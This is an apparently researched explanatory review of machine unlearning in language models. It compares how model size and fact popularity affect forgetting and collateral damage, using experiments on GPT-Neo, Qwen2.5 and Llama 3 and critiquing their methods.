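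Ko and colleagues then added some of the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. Over three rounds, the share of keyword answers with the lowest grade fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, rose to 65.2%, then fell to 27.6%, and they found new gaps with each new search. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar gaps in models that also take images.

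### Perplexity and the spread of damage

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Researchers can compute it on any text without writing questions, and it registers small changes. However, a model's perplexity on a sentence can rise while the model still answers a question about it correctly, or stay low while the model gets the answer wrong.

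Su and colleagues used perplexity in *PreUnlearn* to map how far damage spreads. They grouped Wikipedia passages into 10 topics by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). From each topic they drew 10 forget sets of 50 passages. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, a method that trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. They then tested every unlearned model on passages from all 10 topics.

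Gradient ascent on Llama raised average perplexity to 5.20 times its earlier value on the forgotten passages, 3.80 times on other passages from the same topic and 2.42 times on passages from different topics. All six combinations of model and method produced this order, with collateral damage greatest within the same topic but still present in others. A multiple-choice test of Llama gave the same order.

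The amount of damage varied widely. On the forgotten passages, gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity to 12.85 times its earlier value, while NPO and UNDIAL raised it to only between 1.05 and 1.65 times on either model. Su and colleagues found that unlearning some topics caused wider damage than unlearning others, and that some topics were more easily damaged when others were removed. An experiment with a single forget set could therefore be unrepresentative.

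Su and colleagues then tried to predict their ratio of damage to forgetting, as measured by loss, before any unlearning took place. Calculated from the gradient-ascent averages for Llama, this ratio is about 0.8 on the same topic and 0.5 on different topics. For each pair of a forget set and a test set, they computed 80 features from the texts and their embeddings, such as passage length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between the two sets' average embeddings. They gave the predictors no gradients and no results from unlearned models.

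Three kinds of statistical predictor were trained on nine topics, with each topic left out in turn for testing, and a tenth topic was kept for a final test. On the left-out topics, the best predictor accounted for 82% to 87% of the variation in damage in five of the six combinations of unlearning method and model, and 53% for NPO on Qwen. On the tenth topic, the best results ranged from 58% to 89%. For gradient ascent on Qwen, one predictor accounted for 75% of the variation on that topic and another for only 26%, and a developer would not know in advance which to trust.

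The distance between the average embeddings was the strongest single feature, and damage was lower when the distance was greater. Damage also tended to be greater when the forget set contained long passages or many similar ones. For gradient ascent and NPO on Llama, distance alone ranked the pairs less accurately than the full set of features did, but for UNDIAL on Llama it was about as accurate.

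Su and colleagues propose using the predictor to decide which forget sets need the closest checks, not to replace testing. It is unclear how reliable the ranking is. They report rank correlations of up to 0.93 between predicted and actual damage, but only 0.54 to 0.59 for the full set of features in the control experiment on Llama, even though they describe both as using the same test procedure. They did not compare models of different sizes, and they caution that the features may behave differently at other scales.

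### Comparing a small model with a large one

Suppose researchers make a small and a large model unlearn the same articles, then test both on the same questions about knowledge they should retain. The small model's accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.45, and the large model's from 0.90 to 0.78. The large model has lost more, both in absolute terms (0.12 compared with 0.05) and as a share of its starting score (13% compared with 10%). A chart of final scores would make it look less damaged, because it still answers more questions correctly.

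Correcting for chance can reverse this result. If each question has four options, random guessing will score about 0.25. The small model's score above chance falls from 0.25 to 0.20 (a 20% loss), and the large model's falls from 0.65 to 0.53 (an 18% loss). Readers can make this correction only if researchers publish the score before unlearning and the score expected from guessing.

Free-text answers also tend to score above zero when a model doesn't know the subject. Before any fine-tuning on TOFU, Llama 2 scored 0.36 on ROUGE for questions about the invented authors and Phi-1.5 scored 0.44, presumably because their answers shared common words with the correct ones. A model that had completely forgotten an author should still score about that much. A score of zero would suggest that it had stopped writing normal sentences.

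The example also leaves out how much each model forgot. If the large model forgot three times as much as the small one, it lost only 0.04 on the retained questions for each unit of forgetting, compared with 0.05 for the small model. Running both models for the same number of steps can still produce different amounts of forgetting, so researchers can instead save each model at many points during unlearning and compare the versions that have reached the same forgetting target. A sensible target is the score of a retrained model of the same size, which TOFU and MUSE make practical to obtain.

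Wang, Han and colleagues do the reverse, holding the damage fixed and comparing the forgetting. After unlearning, they mix the old and new weights:

(1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights

The method uses the largest α that preserves a set share of the model's original score on retained data. *GRU* (2025) applies it with shares of 85%, 90% and 95%. The share has to be the same for every model size. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* let Phi-1.5 lose up to 10% of its performance on retained data during tuning but Llama 2 only 5%, which allowed stronger unlearning in the smaller model.

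Either approach needs a trustworthy measure of forgetting. Wang, Han and colleagues recommend extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer someone has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If the model needs the first 2 tokens of a 10-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.8. When they tested how well several measures ranked unlearned models before and after attempts to restore the knowledge, extraction strength was the most consistent overall and ROUGE-L did poorly. But *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ranks ROUGE-L second overall among 13 measures, using a model that also takes images. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) tests 12 measures on a language model, but only at 1 billion parameters. Matching models on more than one measure is therefore safer.

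The models should also know the forget set equally well at the start. They rarely do when it contains real facts, as Borisiuk and colleagues found with their three Llama 3 models. Invented text gives researchers more control, but models given the same fine-tuning may not learn it equally well. After five passes over TOFU, Llama 2 scored 0.98 on ROUGE and Phi-1.5 scored 0.87. Researchers could train every model to the same score, or test only on facts that every model knew beforehand.

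These differences make an apparent size effect in Wang, Han and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They conclude that unlearning is harder in smaller models because Llama 2 generally did better than Phi-1.5. When they removed 5% of TOFU using gradient ascent with a KL penalty, both models lost about 13% of their extraction strength on retained data. On the forget set, Llama 2 lost 88% and Phi-1.5 lost 33%, but with plain gradient ascent Llama 2 lost 9% and Phi-1.5 lost 47%. The models also come from different developers and had different extraction strengths on retained data before unlearning (0.83 for Llama 2 and 0.44 for Phi-1.5), and either difference could have affected the results.

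Learning rates also need to be tuned separately for each model size. Maini and colleagues used the same rate for both of their models, but a rate that suits one size may barely change another or may severely damage it. Wang, Han and colleagues found that results were very sensitive to such settings. For RMU, they chose layer 9 and a scale of 4 in Phi-1.5, but layer 21 and a scale of 2 in Llama 2. In a fair comparison, researchers give each size the same number of tuning attempts and choose the settings using questions that aren't in the final test.

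Small differences may also be noise. According to *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025), TOFU's world-facts test has only 117 questions, so a 0.05 fall in accuracy is about six answers. The random seed, which sets the order of the training data among other things, can change results by itself. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* averages TOFU results over three seeds but reports the training epoch with the best forget quality, which tends to make a method look better than it would in practice. Repeating the experiment with several forget sets also matters, because Wang, Han and colleagues found TOFU's 5% task harder than both the 1% and the 10% tasks.

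## Do larger models lose less when text is unlearned?

Two sets of experiments suggest that larger models lose less when text is unlearned. In 2022, Jang and colleagues removed memorised passages from three GPT-Neo models. The largest model's scores on general tests barely fell, while the smallest model's fell considerably. In 2026, Di Gennaro and colleagues removed invented facts from four Qwen2.5 models, and the larger ones scored higher on retained knowledge afterwards. The first result holds for small forget sets, but the difference is mostly between one very small model and two bigger ones. The second result may only reflect that the larger models scored higher before unlearning.

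Both series stay within one model family, which matters because families can react very differently at the same size. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), unlearning with a KL penalty lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score on the forget set by 2.0 points and did not significantly change its score on the retain set. Qwen3, with the same number of parameters, lost at least 21.7 points on the forget set and at least 11.3 on the retain set under every method compared, including the KL penalty.

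### GPT-Neo and 32 passages

Jang and colleagues took their forget sets from a public collection of 15,000 passages, each 200 tokens long, including emails, patents, court opinions, computer code and software licences. The passages are fairly easy to extract from models trained on the Pile, which is GPT-Neo's training data. For each model, they picked 32 passages at random and ran plain gradient ascent on them, with no retained data. They did this five times with different passages and averaged the results.

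Two measures determined when to stop unlearning. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens in a passage that the model ranks as most likely, given the tokens before them. For extraction likelihood, the model continues the passage from every possible point. The score is the average share of 10-token sequences in the model's continuation that also occur in the real one.

A model that never saw a passage would still guess some of it correctly. Jang and colleagues therefore computed extraction likelihood and memorisation accuracy on 10,000 unseen passages and used the averages as thresholds. The thresholds for the 1.3-billion-parameter model were 5.7% and 33.3% respectively, and those for the other two models were similar. They stopped unlearning when the averages for the 32 passages were below both thresholds.

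| | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction likelihood, before → after | 30.9% → 1.0% | 67.6% → 1.9% | 70.4% → 1.6% |
| Memorisation accuracy, before → after | 77.4% → 27.4% | 92.2% → 30.4% | 93.4% → 31.0% |
| Accuracy on nine tests, before → after | 43.4% → 39.9% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 52.3% → 51.9% |
| Dialogue score, before → after | 9.4 → 2.6 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.5 → 11.1 |
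| Perplexity on the Pile, before → after | 17.8 → 577.6 | 11.5 → 15.8 | 10.4 → 17.9 |
| Passes over the forget set | 17.2 | 13.8 | 10.8 |

Jang and colleagues concluded that larger models are "strong unlearners". Their smallest model lost 3.5 points of accuracy across nine tests of language, common sense and science. It also lost 72% of its dialogue score, which measures how many words a model's reply shares with a reference reply. The largest model lost 0.4 points of accuracy and 3% of its dialogue score. The larger models had memorised far more of the text, yet needed fewer passes to forget it. Each pass was a single update, because all 32 passages went into one batch.

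Much of this design makes for a fair comparison. The three models share a family and a training collection, and they ended at similar distances below their own thresholds. The contrast is sharper after correcting for chance. Random guessing would average roughly 31% on the nine tests, and the smallest model lost about 28% of its accuracy above that level, while the other two lost 2% or less.

The two larger models differ much less from each other. The 2.7-billion model has better dialogue scores, but the accuracy figures are nearly the same. On the Pile, perplexity rose to 1.7 times its earlier value in the 2.7-billion model and 1.4 times in the 1.3-billion one. On Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it rose to 1.3 times in the 2.7-billion model and 1.4 times in the 1.3-billion one. In the smallest model, it rose to 32 times on the Pile and 52 times on Wikitext. Jang and colleagues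 think ascent flattens the probabilities without changing which token is most likely, so perplexity can rise while test accuracy holds steady.

Averaging nine tests also hides changes that cancel out. In the largest model, accuracy on COPA, a test of common sense, fell from 75.0% to an average of 69.2%, but accuracy on Lambada, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, rose from 62.2% to 64.5%. In the smallest model, Lambada accuracy after unlearning ranged from 2.6% to 45.6%, depending on which 32 passages were unlearned.

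The choice of text affected the loss in accuracy at least as much as model size did. When Jang and colleagues removed eight passages at a time from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using 10 passes each time, average accuracy fell by 0.4 points for emails from the energy company Enron and by 4.5 for patent descriptions. That gap is wider than the one between the smallest and largest models in the table.

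Another weakness is that Jang and colleagues used the same main learning rate for all three models and report trying alternatives only on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. On that model, higher rates did more damage, and lower rates failed to reach the threshold within 10 passes. The 125-million-parameter model might have lost less at a rate tuned for it.

The thresholds also require more forgetting than retraining would produce for some passages. One of the software licences begins "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge", and programmers paste it into many files, so a model retrained without one of those files would still be able to reproduce it. The nine tests and the dialogue tasks are all unrelated to the forget sets, so they measure damage only to far knowledge. The experiment did not test whether unlearning one patent damaged knowledge of similar patents.

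### When the forget set grows to 128 passages

Unlearning 128 passages at once lowered accuracy, averaged over the five runs, by 7.5 points in the smallest model, 5.7 in the middle one and 7.9 in the largest. As a share of accuracy above chance, the losses were about 60%, 30% and 37%, so the smallest model still lost the largest share, but the largest model no longer had any advantage over the middle one.

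Of the largest model's five runs, three lost between 2.1 and 3.9 points, and the other two lost 13.6 and 17.5. In the worst run, memorisation accuracy ended at 16.5%, less than half the 34.0% threshold, so unlearning had continued well past the point where it should have stopped. Because the runs vary so much, their average is weak evidence about the effect of size.

The models needed no more updates than before, so the number of updates can't explain the extra damage. The 1.3-billion-parameter model took about 7 on average, compared with 14 for 32 passages. One possible explanation is that the gradient for many passages together is dominated by what they share, such as ordinary English grammar and vocabulary, which is also needed to predict all other text. Consistent with this, Jang and colleagues found that unstructured prose tended to cause more damage than structured text such as code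 and lists of email addresses.

Jang and colleagues avoided most of the harm by splitting the 128 passages into four groups of 32 and unlearning each group to the threshold before starting the next. Average accuracy hardly changed at any model size, even though the models forgot the same 128 passages. Groups that a model had already forgotten stayed forgotten, and the later groups took only one or two passes each.

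Jang and colleagues suggest that the later groups were easy to unlearn because the passages resemble one another. If so, gradient ascent on the first group had already weakened something general, perhaps the model's tendency to continue familiar text word for word. The method would then be less selective than it looks, although the weakening barely showed in the nine tests.

Splitting the forget set may not help with larger deletions. In the MUSE news experiment, utility tended to fall with each of four successive requests, but each request covered about 0.8 million tokens, compared with 6,400 in a group of 32 passages.

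### Later experiments on the same models

GPT-Neo dates from 2021 but remained a common choice for tests of this kind. Tan, Qu and colleagues say in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) that they used GPT-Neo and Llama 2 because earlier researchers had mostly developed the competing methods on them.

*Learn while Unlearn* (2024) reported much worse results for the test with 128 passages, using gradient ascent from Jang and colleagues' released code on the same three model sizes. Accuracy on the nine tests fell from 43.5% to 35.1% in the smallest model, from 49.7% to 34.0% in the middle one and from 52.4% to 34.0% in the largest. All three ended close to guessing, so the largest model lost the most because it started with the highest accuracy. In one example, the output was only the word "the", repeated.

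These runs cut memorisation accuracy to 19.1%, 8.1% and 18.7%, far below the thresholds from 2022 and much further than needed. The paper gives batch sizes of 4 and 8, which would mean several updates in every pass and make overshooting more likely. Jang and colleagues had found that batches smaller than the forget set harmed general ability. The collapse shows that size doesn't protect a model from careless gradient ascent, but not which model would have lost most if all had forgotten the same amount.

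The same paper also tested methods that restrain the update. With a KL penalty, the three models lost 0.9, 2.3 and 1.1 points of accuracy, in order of size. With the paper's own method, which also trains the model on passages similar to the forgotten ones, they lost 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. These results give a better comparison because extraction likelihood ended at a similar level in all six cases, between 3.4% and 4.9%.

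Larger models did not consistently lose less under either method, and the middle-sized model lost the most under both. Unlike in the 2022 results, the smallest model did not collapse. Much of the advantage that Jang and colleagues saw may therefore come from larger models withstanding plain gradient ascent for longer rather than forgetting more precisely.

The larger models even did worse on one measure under the KL penalty. *Learn while Unlearn* had GPT-4 rate the models' continuations of forgotten passages for coherence and for leaked information. GPT-4 rated the two larger models well below the smallest, and their text was also much less varied.

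*UNDIAL* (2024), which introduced the method of that name, shows how much comparisons between model sizes depend on matching the amount forgotten. It used the same collection of passages on the two larger GPT-Neo models. At the same setting, with LoRA adapters, a score of language capability fell by 0.025 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and by 0.005 in the 2.7-billion-parameter model, an apparent fivefold advantage for the larger one.

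But the larger model also kept more of the text it was meant to forget, with a final memorisation score of 0.151, compared with 0.091 for the smaller model. A stronger setting lowered the larger model's score to 0.089, but its capability score then fell by 0.026, almost exactly as much as the smaller model's. The larger model had started from a higher memorisation score (0.389 compared with 0.344), so it forgot slightly more for nearly the same damage. This advantage is small and is based on one run of each kind.

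### The Qwen2.5 series

Di Gennaro and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no systematic study of how model size affects unlearning, and ran one on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on all of TOFU and then unlearned 10% of it, once with SimNPO, whose updates shrink as the text being unlearned becomes less probable, and once with margin self-correction (MASC), which stops by itself.

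After averaging each score over several random seeds, they fitted a power law:

score = C × N^α,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The exponent α gives the effect of size. At α = 0, size makes no difference, and at α = 0.15, doubling the size raises the score by about 11%. The last two columns below follow from the fitted constants. Lower is better for ROUGE, because these are questions about forgotten authors, and higher is better for utility.

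| Method and score after unlearning | α | R² | Fitted score at 0.5 billion | Fitted score at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, ROUGE on forgotten questions | −0.004 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SimNPO, ROUGE on reworded questions | 0.019 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| SimNPO, utility | 0.149 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| MASC, ROUGE on forgotten questions | 0.018 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| MASC, ROUGE on reworded questions | −0.041 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
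| MASC, utility | 0.157 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

R² is the share of the variation between sizes that the fitted curve accounts for. The forget scores have low R² values and exponents near zero, so they show no clear trend. Utility follows the curve closely. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest and about 1.5 times the utility. The two methods work quite differently but gave nearly the same exponent, so the trend probably isn't caused by MASC's stopping rule.

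Di Gennaro and colleagues take this to mean that larger models offer a better trade-off, because they forget a similar amount but retain more knowledge. However, they do not report the Qwen models' utility before unlearning, so readers cannot calculate how much each model lost.

Their fine-tuning results suggest that the larger models started well ahead. Before unlearning, ROUGE on the questions later targeted for forgetting scaled with model size to the power 0.269, doubling between the smallest model and the largest. The models learned about the retained authors in the same fine-tuning, so their scores on those authors probably rose similarly. ROUGE on the retained authors is one of the nine numbers that make up utility. Six of the others cover real authors and the world, which larger models also tend to know more about.

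The published curve fits three cases. If utility before unlearning was also 1.5 times as high in the largest model, the smallest and largest models lost the same share of it to unlearning. If it was twice as high, the largest model lost a greater share. If it was less than 1.5 times as high, the largest model lost a smaller share, and size did protect retained knowledge.

The larger models also forgot more, which counts in their favour. After fine-tuning, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, had a ROUGE score close to 1 on the original questions, so the smallest model's must have been around 0.5. Unlearning brought both to about 0.4. The largest model's score therefore fell several times as much as the smallest's, and if both lost the same share of their utility, unlearning was more precise in the largest model.

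It is also unclear whether 0.4 is the right target at every size. Before any fine-tuning on TOFU, the smallest model scored 0.20 on these questions and the largest 0.43. Unlearning returned the largest model roughly to its original score but left the smallest at nearly twice its original score. Some of that excess could be harmless, because a model retrained on only the other 180 authors would still have learned the style of TOFU's answers. Di Gennaro and colleagues do not report scores for retrained Qwen models, which would show how much of the excess is harmless.

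ROUGE may miss knowledge that survives unlearning. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) found that gradient ascent made larger models better at suppressing answers to questions, but they still preserved the same information in biographies.

Two features of the set-up may also have favoured some sizes over others. Di Gennaro and colleagues list one set of MASC settings for TOFU and don't mention tuning them for each model. The LoRA adapters that MASC trains have a fixed rank of 16, so they make up a smaller share of the weights in a wider model. That smaller share could limit the damage in larger models for reasons unrelated to how they store knowledge.

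The curve can't be extended far, because utility has a maximum of 1 and both fits would reach it at about 170 billion parameters. The trend has to level off before that, but the four model sizes, all at or below 7 billion parameters, don't show where.

These size comparisons tested unlearning on either passages that a model could recite or facts it had recently learned in fine-tuning. None used questions about hazardous knowledge, such as those in WMDP. Borisiuk and colleagues' results for Llama 3 suggest that unlearning may work differently on well-known facts, which appear in thousands of pre-training documents.

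## Why can removing well-known facts do more damage in a larger model?

The main evidence that size can make unlearning less precise comes from Borisiuk and colleagues, who removed well-known and obscure facts from three Llama 3 models. When they used gradient ascent on the well-known facts, the score on retained facts fell by 0.05 at 1 billion parameters, 0.25 at 3 billion and 0.58 at 8 billion. They argue that models store often-seen facts redundantly, so only a strong update can remove them, and a strong update also harms other knowledge. But the two smaller models had barely learned most of the facts, and larger models lost less on a broad test of academic knowledge.

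### How UNLamb separates well-known facts from obscure ones

The benchmark, UNLamb, has about 11,600 questions, each with one correct answer. They come from PopQA, an older collection based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Borisiuk and colleagues ranked the questions by popularity, meaning the average monthly views of the Wikipedia page on the question's subject (France, for "What is the capital of France?"). They used page views to estimate how often a fact appears in training text, which outsiders cannot count for Llama 3.

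The least-viewed 5%, 10% or 15% of questions form the rare forget set, and the most-viewed ones form a popular forget set of the same size. At 10%, each forget set has 1,160 questions, and the middle 80% are the retained facts. Two smaller sets of retained facts test near knowledge. One has about 200 questions that share a subject with a forgotten fact, and the other has about 1,700 that share an answer with one.

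The shared-subject test is hard to interpret because many of its questions may be about different things with the same name, such as a film and a novel. Every question about France, for example, has the same popularity, so nearly all of them should fall in the same forget set, leaving hardly any for the test.

Borisiuk and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on all the questions for five passes. They then unlearned each forget set separately, with two passes of gradient ascent (GA), gradient difference, NPO or RMU. They scored answers by ROUGE-L recall and used MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to look for damage far from the forgotten facts.

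### What gradient ascent did at each size

These are the scores before and after GA on the 10% forget sets:

| | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unlearning popular facts** | | | |
| Forgotten facts | 0.456 → 0.100 | 0.816 → 0.087 | 1.000 → 0.191 |
| Retained facts | 0.129 → 0.077 | 0.341 → 0.088 | 0.989 → 0.409 |
| Same subject | 0.115 → 0.056 | 0.337 → 0.036 | 1.000 → 0.318 |
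| Same answer | 0.348 → 0.272 | 0.556 → 0.246 | 0.989 → 0.564 |
| MMLU | 0.435 → 0.386 | 0.601 → 0.579 | 0.670 → 0.659 |
| **Unlearning rare facts** | | | |
| Forgotten facts | 0.160 → 0.019 | 0.211 → 0.051 | 0.969 → 0.633 |
| Retained facts | 0.129 → 0.056 | 0.341 → 0.133 | 0.989 → 0.867 |
| MMLU | 0.435 → 0.389 | 0.601 → 0.593 | 0.670 → 0.670 |

After unlearning popular facts, the 8-billion model lost by far the most points on retained facts, but the 3-billion model lost the largest share of its starting score. The 1-billion model kept 60% of its starting score, the 3-billion model 26% and the 8-billion model 41%.

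On MMLU, by contrast, the larger models lost less. Scores fell by 0.049, 0.022 and 0.011, from the smallest model to the largest. Those losses are about 26%, 6% and 3% of each model's original score above the 0.25 or so expected from guessing. HellaSwag scores fell by 0.033, 0.043 and 0.039, with no clear trend.

Both results could be true because UNLamb's retained facts are much closer to the forget set than MMLU's questions are. The retained facts and the facts in the forget set come from the same database, have the same short form, and were used in the same fine-tuning.

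The MMLU trend also has a weakness, because almost any further training at these settings seems to have harmed the 1-billion-parameter model, whatever it was meant to forget. The model lost nearly as much on MMLU when the target was rare facts as when it was well-known ones. Under gradient difference it lost 0.050, even though its score on the rare facts fell only from 0.160 to 0.130.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, unlearning rare facts did much less damage to retained facts than unlearning popular ones, with the retained score falling only to 0.867. This was partly because the model forgot less of what it was meant to forget. It could still answer most of the rare questions afterwards, with a score of 0.633, compared with 0.191 for the popular ones. In the 1-billion model, unlearning rare facts did slightly more harm to retained facts than unlearning popular ones.

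### The smaller models had little to lose

After five passes of fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.129 on the facts it was supposed to retain, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.989. The larger model could therefore lose more than seven times as much during unlearning. Much of the increase in absolute damage with model size reflects how much each model had learned.

Borisiuk and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They say poor memorisation of rare facts limits what can be learned from the two smaller models, and they call 8 billion parameters the minimum for a meaningful test. They also conclude that unlearning is most effective on models of at least that size, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that popular facts are harder to remove from larger models. Only one model had memorised the material well, so the experiment does not strongly support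 either claim about size.

The training settings further weaken the comparison. Borisiuk and colleagues used the same learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the same number of passes for all three models, and ran everything with one random seed. On the 15% rare set, GA at a rate of 10⁻⁵ left the 8-billion model almost unchanged, with scores of 0.941 on the facts to be forgotten and 0.985 on those to be retained. At twice that rate, the scores were 0.021 and 0.038. They don't report testing other learning rates on the smaller models, so the shared rate may have suited some sizes better than others.

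The size of the forget set had a similar effect. With GA at the usual rate, the 8-billion-parameter model forgot almost nothing when the popular set was 5% of the questions, but scored zero on everything in UNLamb when the set was 15%. The 10% results therefore come from a narrow range between no effect and collapse.

Poor initial learning has undermined other tests of unlearning too. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied models that take images as well as text. When fine-tuned on two existing benchmarks of invented people, models learned so few of the names and jobs that later unlearning scores meant little. The paper introduces a new benchmark with 100 questions about each person. After fine-tuning on it, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 reproduced 91.5% of the personal details exactly, and the 13-billion version reproduced 96.4%.

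They then unlearned a fifth of the data with the same settings at both sizes. On questions that named the person, GA cut exact answers about the forgotten people to 27.1% in the smaller model but only to 40.0% in the larger one. Exact answers about retained people fell to 56.7% in the smaller model and 68.3% in the larger one, so the larger model kept more of both. Across all questions, relative to accuracy before unlearning, the smaller model lost about 0.54 points of retained knowledge for each point of forgetting with GA, and the larger one lost 0.50. The corresponding losses were 0.59 and 0.55 with NPO, and 0.27 and 0.33 with gradient difference.

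Once both models had learned the material, near damage per unit of forgetting was about the same at both sizes. On MMBench, a broad test for models that take images, GA lowered the smaller model's score by 1.7 points and the larger one's by 0.25. That agrees with the MMLU results for Llama 3. The experiment used invented people, so it does not test facts that a model has seen thousands of times.

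Results for much larger models may not exist. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that most experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Popular and rare facts at similar levels of forgetting

After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored almost perfectly on both kinds of fact, so its results also allow a comparison of the damage per unit of forgetting. The ratios below are calculated from Borisiuk and colleagues' published scores. Gradient difference barely changed the model's score on popular facts at the 10% setting, so its row uses the 15% sets and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

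| Method | Rare: loss on forgotten facts | Rare: loss on retained facts | Rare: ratio | Popular: loss on forgotten facts | Popular: loss on retained facts | Popular: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.336 | 0.122 | 0.36 | 0.809 | 0.580 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.053 | 0.26 | 0.589 | 0.158 | 0.27 |
| Gradient difference | 0.404 | 0.218 | 0.54 | 0.790 | 0.428 | 0.54 |
| RMU | 0.243 | 0.367 | 1.51 | 0.118 | 0.393 | 3.33 |

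With GA and RMU, the model lost about twice as much retained knowledge per unit of forgetting when unlearning popular facts as when unlearning rare ones. With NPO and gradient difference, the loss per unit was no higher for popular facts, and unlearning them did more total damage mainly because the model forgot more of them.

GA's higher ratio for popular facts may have a similar cause, since its updates do not weaken once a model has forgotten the target. In a run on the 15% popular set with a lower learning rate of 10⁻⁵, GA cut the score on forgotten facts by half and the score on retained facts by only 0.148. The resulting ratio of 0.30 is slightly below the ratio for rare facts in the table.

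Borisiuk and colleagues varied λ, the weight that gradient difference gives to retained data, and two of their runs produced nearly the same amount of forgetting. With λ at 0.1, the score on rare facts fell to 0.71 and the retained score to 0.90. With λ at 0.3, the score on well-known facts fell slightly further, to 0.68, yet the retained score was 0.94. At this mild level of forgetting, removing well-known facts did less damage to retained knowledge, provided the developer chose a different λ for them.

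The score after unlearning depended much more on λ for popular facts than for rare ones. As λ rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the score rose from 0.23 to 0.92 on popular facts, but only from 0.71 to 0.80 on rare facts. A developer who picks λ badly will therefore either leave the popular facts in place or badly damage the model. This is better evidence for the narrow range of safe settings that Borisiuk and colleagues describe than for more damage at every setting.

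Their results are mixed on whether popular facts need more aggressive settings, although they say that popular facts consistently do. At the lowest learning rate on the 15% sets, GA cut the popular score from 0.999 to 0.499 but the rare score only from 0.973 to 0.941. In Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma, the pattern was reversed. Using GA to unlearn popular facts lowered their score from 0.91 to 0.85 and did not harm retained facts, whereas using it on rare facts lowered their score from 0.46 to 0.25 and the retained score by 0.10.

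Even under NPO, unlearning popular facts and unlearning rare ones differ in how much they damage near knowledge. For each unit of forgetting, facts sharing a subject with the target lost 0.39 when the target was popular and 0.15 when it was rare. Facts sharing an answer with the target lost slightly less for popular targets (0.26) than for rare ones (0.34). If the shared-subject test is valid, unlearning a well-known fact about France does more harm to other facts about France, but not to other questions with the answer "Paris".

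### Is redundant storage the cause?

Borisiuk and colleagues argue that popular facts resist removal because pre-training encodes them redundantly. In their account, a weak update suppresses only part of the stored information, so the model can still produce the answer, and an update strong enough to remove all of it also damages other knowledge. They did not examine the weights to test this explanation. Repeated exposure to a fact in training could instead strengthen a single stored association, which would also take a larger update to remove.

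Fine-tuning adds another difference between the popular and rare facts. Before it, the 8-billion-parameter model had already learned roughly half of the popular facts but almost none of the rare ones, which it learned in the five passes of fine-tuning just before unlearning. Recently learned facts may be easier to remove whatever their popularity, so comparing them with older knowledge does not isolate the effect of repetition in pre-training.

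*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* provides better evidence on frequency. One of its experiments used OLMo-7B, whose pre-training text is public, so the researchers could count how often the two parts of a fact appeared within 200 tokens of each other. They collected country capitals, book authors and a mixed set of Wikipedia questions, and split each collection into thirds by frequency. The median count in the top third was at least 100 times that in the bottom third. They then unlearned 100 facts from either the top or the bottom third while training on the middle third as retained data.

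When unlearning caused the same loss of general ability, accuracy on reworded questions fell less for frequent facts than for infrequent ones. Comparing at equal damage avoids the main flaw in the UNLamb comparison, so frequency probably makes a fact harder to remove without harming other abilities. In the same paper's tests on small models trained from scratch, a tenfold difference in frequency had a similar effect at every size. The OLMo experiment covers only one size, and we can't tell from either experiment whether the frequent facts had more copies in the weights or just stronger ones.

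A model can also reach its knowledge of a famous person by more than one route. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) described people and companies without naming them and asked 8-billion-parameter models to pick another true fact about each. After unlearning, a model that reasons in writing before it answers worked out the supposedly forgotten name in over 74% of cases for popular subjects. It never produced the names of obscure subjects but still chose the right fact 60% to 90% of the time. Because knowledge of both popular and obscure subjects survived, this is weak evidence that redundancy is special to popular facts. GA had also barely reduced that model's score on direct questions, from 0.311 to 0.272.

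Redundant storage would not clearly lead to more damage in larger models either. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the 13-billion-parameter model was harder to make forget because larger models store information more redundantly. They attribute its steadier general scores to more resilient internal representations. If extra copies protect the facts a developer wants to remove, they should also protect the popular facts meant to be kept. Damage would grow with size only if the stronger update needed for removal outweighed that protection.

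Testing this explanation would require models of several sizes that recall the same facts equally well before unlearning. Researchers could train them on invented facts, repeating some far more often than others, and then train them further on the rare ones until the models are equally confident in both. If removing the often-repeated facts still did more damage at the same level of forgetting, confidence alone could not be the reason. A second test would disable parts of the network one at a time to see whether a fact is stored in many copies, in which case it should survive the loss of any one part, or as a single strong association, in which case it should not.

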